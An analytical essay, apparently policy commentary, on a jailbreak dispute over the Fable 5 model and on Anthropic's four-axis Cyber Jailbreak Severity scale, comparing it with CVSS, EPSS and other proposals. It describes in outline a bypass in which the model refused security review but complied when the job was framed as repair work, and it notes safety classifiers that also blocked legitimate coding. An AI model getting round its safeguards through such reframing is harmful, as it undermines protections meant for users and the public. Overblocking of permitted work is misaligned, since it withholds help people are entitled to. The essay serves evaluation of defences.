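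The government evidently thought the jailbreak was serious, but said much less about why. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says the administration attributed the report of the jailbreak to a "highly credible trusted partner". It says the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence.

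Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, believes she was the only outside expert to have read the Amazon paper. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used code with known vulnerabilities and code in which they had planted new ones. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work, and they needed several manual steps to turn its answers into test scripts. She regards this as normal defensive work, not a bypass. Anthropic had sent her the paper, but she told The Atlantic that it wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

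More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The letter is weaker evidence about the jailbreak than it seems, because Moussouris says her fellow signatories hadn't read the paper. The government's motives were also in doubt. It had already blacklisted Anthropic that year in a dispute over military uses of its models, and Senator Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, asked whether objective security concerns were behind the order.

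Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in the paper but is less informative about the technique. If a small model can find every flaw in the test code, Fable 5 can't show an advantage there, even if the technique would help Fable 5 find flaws in other code that no other model could. Testers would have to try the technique on harder code to find out. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but it has not published such a test.

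### Four scores and a level

Anthropic outlined its scale when Fable 5 returned and published a fuller draft within days. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic calls it the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, and an assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output that matches or greatly speeds up a cybersecurity expert and would have severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if an expert has to sort the good answers from the bad.
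- **Breadth** is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort, and how little skill with language models, an attacker who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets 0.

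The assessor adds up the scores, and the total determines one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. In its examples, reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), a public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while help with a harmless database attack like those in common tutorials is CJS-0.

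If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum rating, and the assessor may assign a higher one. Reasons to do so include a single output that is dangerous in itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a combination with other open findings that makes the risk materially worse.

If Anthropic is right that the Amazon technique added no capability, the technique would rate CJS-0. An official who thought it could do more would start from a different score on the first axis. The two sides could have used the scale to see where they disagreed, but they would still have needed the harder test.

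### The same answer in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The Apache project released a fix on 10 December 2021. According to Rapid7, the flaw scored 10, the maximum, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity scale for software flaws.

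In two of Anthropic's hypothetical entries, a jailbroken model discovers Log4Shell in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could. The jailbreak rates as severe because it gives attackers something valuable. In a third entry, a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw, but every scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model does the same thing in all three entries, and the ratings differ because the other tools available to attackers have changed.

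The zero measures only the harm that today's jailbreak adds. Log4Shell itself is still among the most commonly exploited vulnerabilities, according to US government reporting cited in IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, but attackers don't need a jailbreak to find it, so the jailbreak adds nothing to that harm. ΔCDF likewise leaves out a plant's ordinary risk.

The example exposes a problem with measuring capability gain against the tools available at the time of assessment, as Anthropic does. Suppose attackers had used such a jailbreak throughout November 2021 and the developer assessed it the following January. The jailbreak would score zero, even though for a month it had given attackers a flaw that hardly anyone else could find. A developer could therefore lower its ratings by assessing late. To measure how much harm the jailbreak had done, an assessor would score it against the tools available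 in November.

The comparison also includes other companies' AI models. If a rival released an equally capable model with no safeguards, every matching jailbreak of Fable 5 would drop to CJS-0, even though nobody had fixed anything. This is reasonable for deciding how urgently to respond, but for grading the developer it has the usual drawback of measures relative to competitors, which is that a rival's actions can change the grade.

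### Where the axes fit in the formula

The incremental-risk formula multiplies the attempt rate, the exposure time, the rise in an attempt's chance of success (P_deg − P_int), and the damage per success. The four axes mostly concern the rise in the chance of success.

| Axis | Closest term in the formula |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | P_deg − P_int, and partly damage per success |
| Breadth | P_deg, if an attack needs several kinds of help; damage or attempt rate, if more targets become available |
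| Ease of weaponization | P_deg, because evasion costs less |
| Discoverability | P_deg, because more attackers know the technique; attempt rate, if publicity attracts more of them |

The rule about zero capability gain follows exactly from this formula. If P_deg equals P_int, the product is zero, no matter how long the weakness lasted or how many people could reach it.

No axis covers exposure time, the number of users or the number of people attempting attacks. Discoverability comes closest to covering the number of attackers, but it describes how easily an attacker could get the technique, so a public jailbreak gets the top score on this axis whether five people a year want to use it or five thousand. The assessor can raise the level when a fix will take long, which loosely accounts for future exposure, but the scale doesn't account for how long the weakness had already existed.

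Suppose the same jailbreak works on two services that run the same model. One is a small trial, which the developer repairs after an hour. The other is the developer's main product, where the jailbreak works for 180 days. The jailbreak gets the same four scores on both services because the technique is identical. For the main product, the earlier invented numbers apply: 50 attempts a year and a rise of 0.3 percentage points in the chance of success. The trial has a thousandth as many attempts.

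| | Trial service | Main product |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 0.05 | 50 |
| Exposure time | 1 hour | 180 days |
| Expected extra successes | 0.000000017 | 0.074 |

The second finding is about 4.3 million times as bad as the first. The ratio is smaller if attackers were already waiting for the safeguard to fail, falling to about 3,500 with ten people waiting on the main product and a thousandth as many on the trial. On a scale with tenfold bands like the NRC's, the two findings would still be at least three bands apart. On the CJS scale they get the same level unless the assessor raises one of them, and Anthropic does not list a long period of past exposure as a reason to do so.

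The scale also covers only jailbreaks. When Anthropic's classifiers failed to run on its contractor platforms for eleven months, nobody needed a technique to get past them, so the last two axes did not apply.

### Adding instead of multiplying

Risk is a product, and the CJS scale is a sum. This isn't necessarily a mistake. If every point on every axis multiplies the risk by the same number b, then for scores c, r, w and d,

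bᶜ × bʳ × bʷ × bᵈ = b^(c + r + w + d).

Adding the scores is then the same as multiplying the factors, and the total is the logarithm of the risk. One would expect the levels on such a scale to rise exponentially.

A logarithmic scale cannot express a factor of zero, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Anthropic's stop rule handles this for capability gain, the axis where a true zero is most likely. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for jailbreaks, publishes a score without such a rule. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a formula that adds up the share of vendors affected (weighted 25 percent), the share of models affected (15 percent), the technique's flexibility across subjects (30 percent) and the danger of its outputs (30 percent). A jailbreak that worked on every model and every subject but produced nothing dangerous would still score 7 out of 10.

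The other condition is harder to meet, because an extra point must raise the risk by the same factor on every axis. Suppose that all four axes ran from 0 to 4, that each extra point of breadth doubled the risk, and that each extra point of discoverability multiplied it by ten. Two jailbreaks each score 2 for capability gain and 2 for ease of weaponization. One is broad but secret, scoring 4 for breadth and 0 for discoverability, and the other is narrow but public, scoring 0 and 4. Both total 8, but the narrow one carries 10⁴/2⁴ = 625 times the risk of the broad one.

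The levels may also be too close together. If four points made up one level, and each level meant five times the risk, a point would multiply the risk by only about 1.5, and moving a jailbreak from 0 to 4 on discoverability would multiply it by five. That may be too small an increase, because a technique at 0 is known to one trusted researcher and a technique at 4 can be looked up by anybody. In the earlier invented example, the gain rose tenfold when a weakness appeared on a forum, even though one tester in ten had already found it.

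These numbers are illustrative, and Anthropic claims only that its levels are exponential in spirit. Someone could calibrate the axes by running scored jailbreaks through an uplift model and checking how much each point changed the result. Until then, the total is reasonable for sorting jailbreaks into rough groups, but it doesn't measure how many times more serious one jailbreak is than another.

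### The case for a quick score

A developer that has just received a jailbreak report doesn't know who else has the technique, how long it has worked or how many people attempt serious cyberattacks each year. But it can try the jailbreak on a range of tasks and compare the answers with what other tools produce, which is enough to assign a CJS level within hours or days. By comparison, the NRC allows 255 days to decide the colour of a finding.

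At that moment the missing terms also matter less. A developer with two open jailbreaks needs to know which is adding risk faster, because it can't shorten exposure that has already happened. If both affect the same model, the attempt rate roughly cancels out of the comparison. The score works best as a rough substitute for the *rate* at which a weakness adds risk, which is how Anthropic proposes to use it. It says it will start preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate a power grid, as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

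A common vocabulary would also help. During the suspension, one side talked about diversion to foreign militaries and the other about simple bugs, which made their positions hard to compare. If both sides had given four separate scores, each would at least have had to state what it thought the technique could do.

However, the level does not measure the downsides of responding. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from finding bugs. The classifier that blocked the Amazon technique also blocked more legitimate coding work, and if the technique gave attackers nothing, blocking it did not improve security.

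### What software security learned from severity scores

The most detailed outside criticism, Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), draws on security teams' nearly two decades of experience with CVSS. It cites research in which choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone did no better than choosing at random. The score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped setting federal repair deadlines by CVSS and moved to a decision procedure that takes such facts into account.

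A separate system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that using EPSS can reduce risk as much as a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the repair work. According to the newsletter, a jailbreak scale will probably need similar additions, above all an account of where the model runs. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's production systems than in a customer-service chatbot.

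AI developers may be better placed than software makers to add evidence of exploitation, because every request to a hosted model passes through their servers. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, partly to study jailbreaks. But if it deletes all the data after 30 days, its logs would cover only a sixth of a 180-day exposure.

On 26 June, before Anthropic had published its own axes, CNAS proposed a different set: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality, unlocks and diffusion resemble the CJS scale's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. Depth, which has no direct equivalent in the CJS scale, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a long conversation or an extended task that the model carries out alone. For Fable 5, the UK AI Security Institute needed hours to develop a jailbreak for single exchanges and days to extend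 it to agentic work, according to Anthropic documentation cited by CNAS. The CNAS axes also leave out exposure time.

Anthropic asked for criticism of its scale and has not published a revised version. The text on its website is still labelled an early draft.

### Who assigns the score

The rule that judgement can only raise a level stops a developer from using judgement to lower a bad result, but it doesn't constrain the four scores themselves. If a developer gives a jailbreak of its own model a zero for capability gain, the assessment ends and no minimum applies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale but point out that developers have a reason to understate severity, since they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Anthropic judges submissions to its older bounty programme by an internal rubric at its sole discretion.

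CNAS would have the government rate jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test them on other companies' models, assess the severity and decide what to make public. Running the attack on other models would produce much of the evidence needed to assess capability gain. But in the Fable 5 case the government was a party to the dispute, and its critics suspected it of hostility to the company it was judging.

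Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer an independent clearinghouse modeled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has taken reports of software flaws since 1988, arranged fixes with every affected company and then published advisories. In the meantime, they want developers to publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. They would also limit confidentiality agreements to harmful outputs and full prompts, so that researchers could describe their findings in general terms once a fix was in place or a set period had passed.

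Anthropic's new reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 meets some of these demands. Researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, may publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and may warn other affected companies, but they aren't paid. Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological and nuclear jailbreaks forbids disclosure without consent, even of weaknesses the company has fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

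The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long each took to fix. An analyst could combine the repair times with the severity scores to estimate at least the part of the exposure that comes after someone reports a jailbreak.
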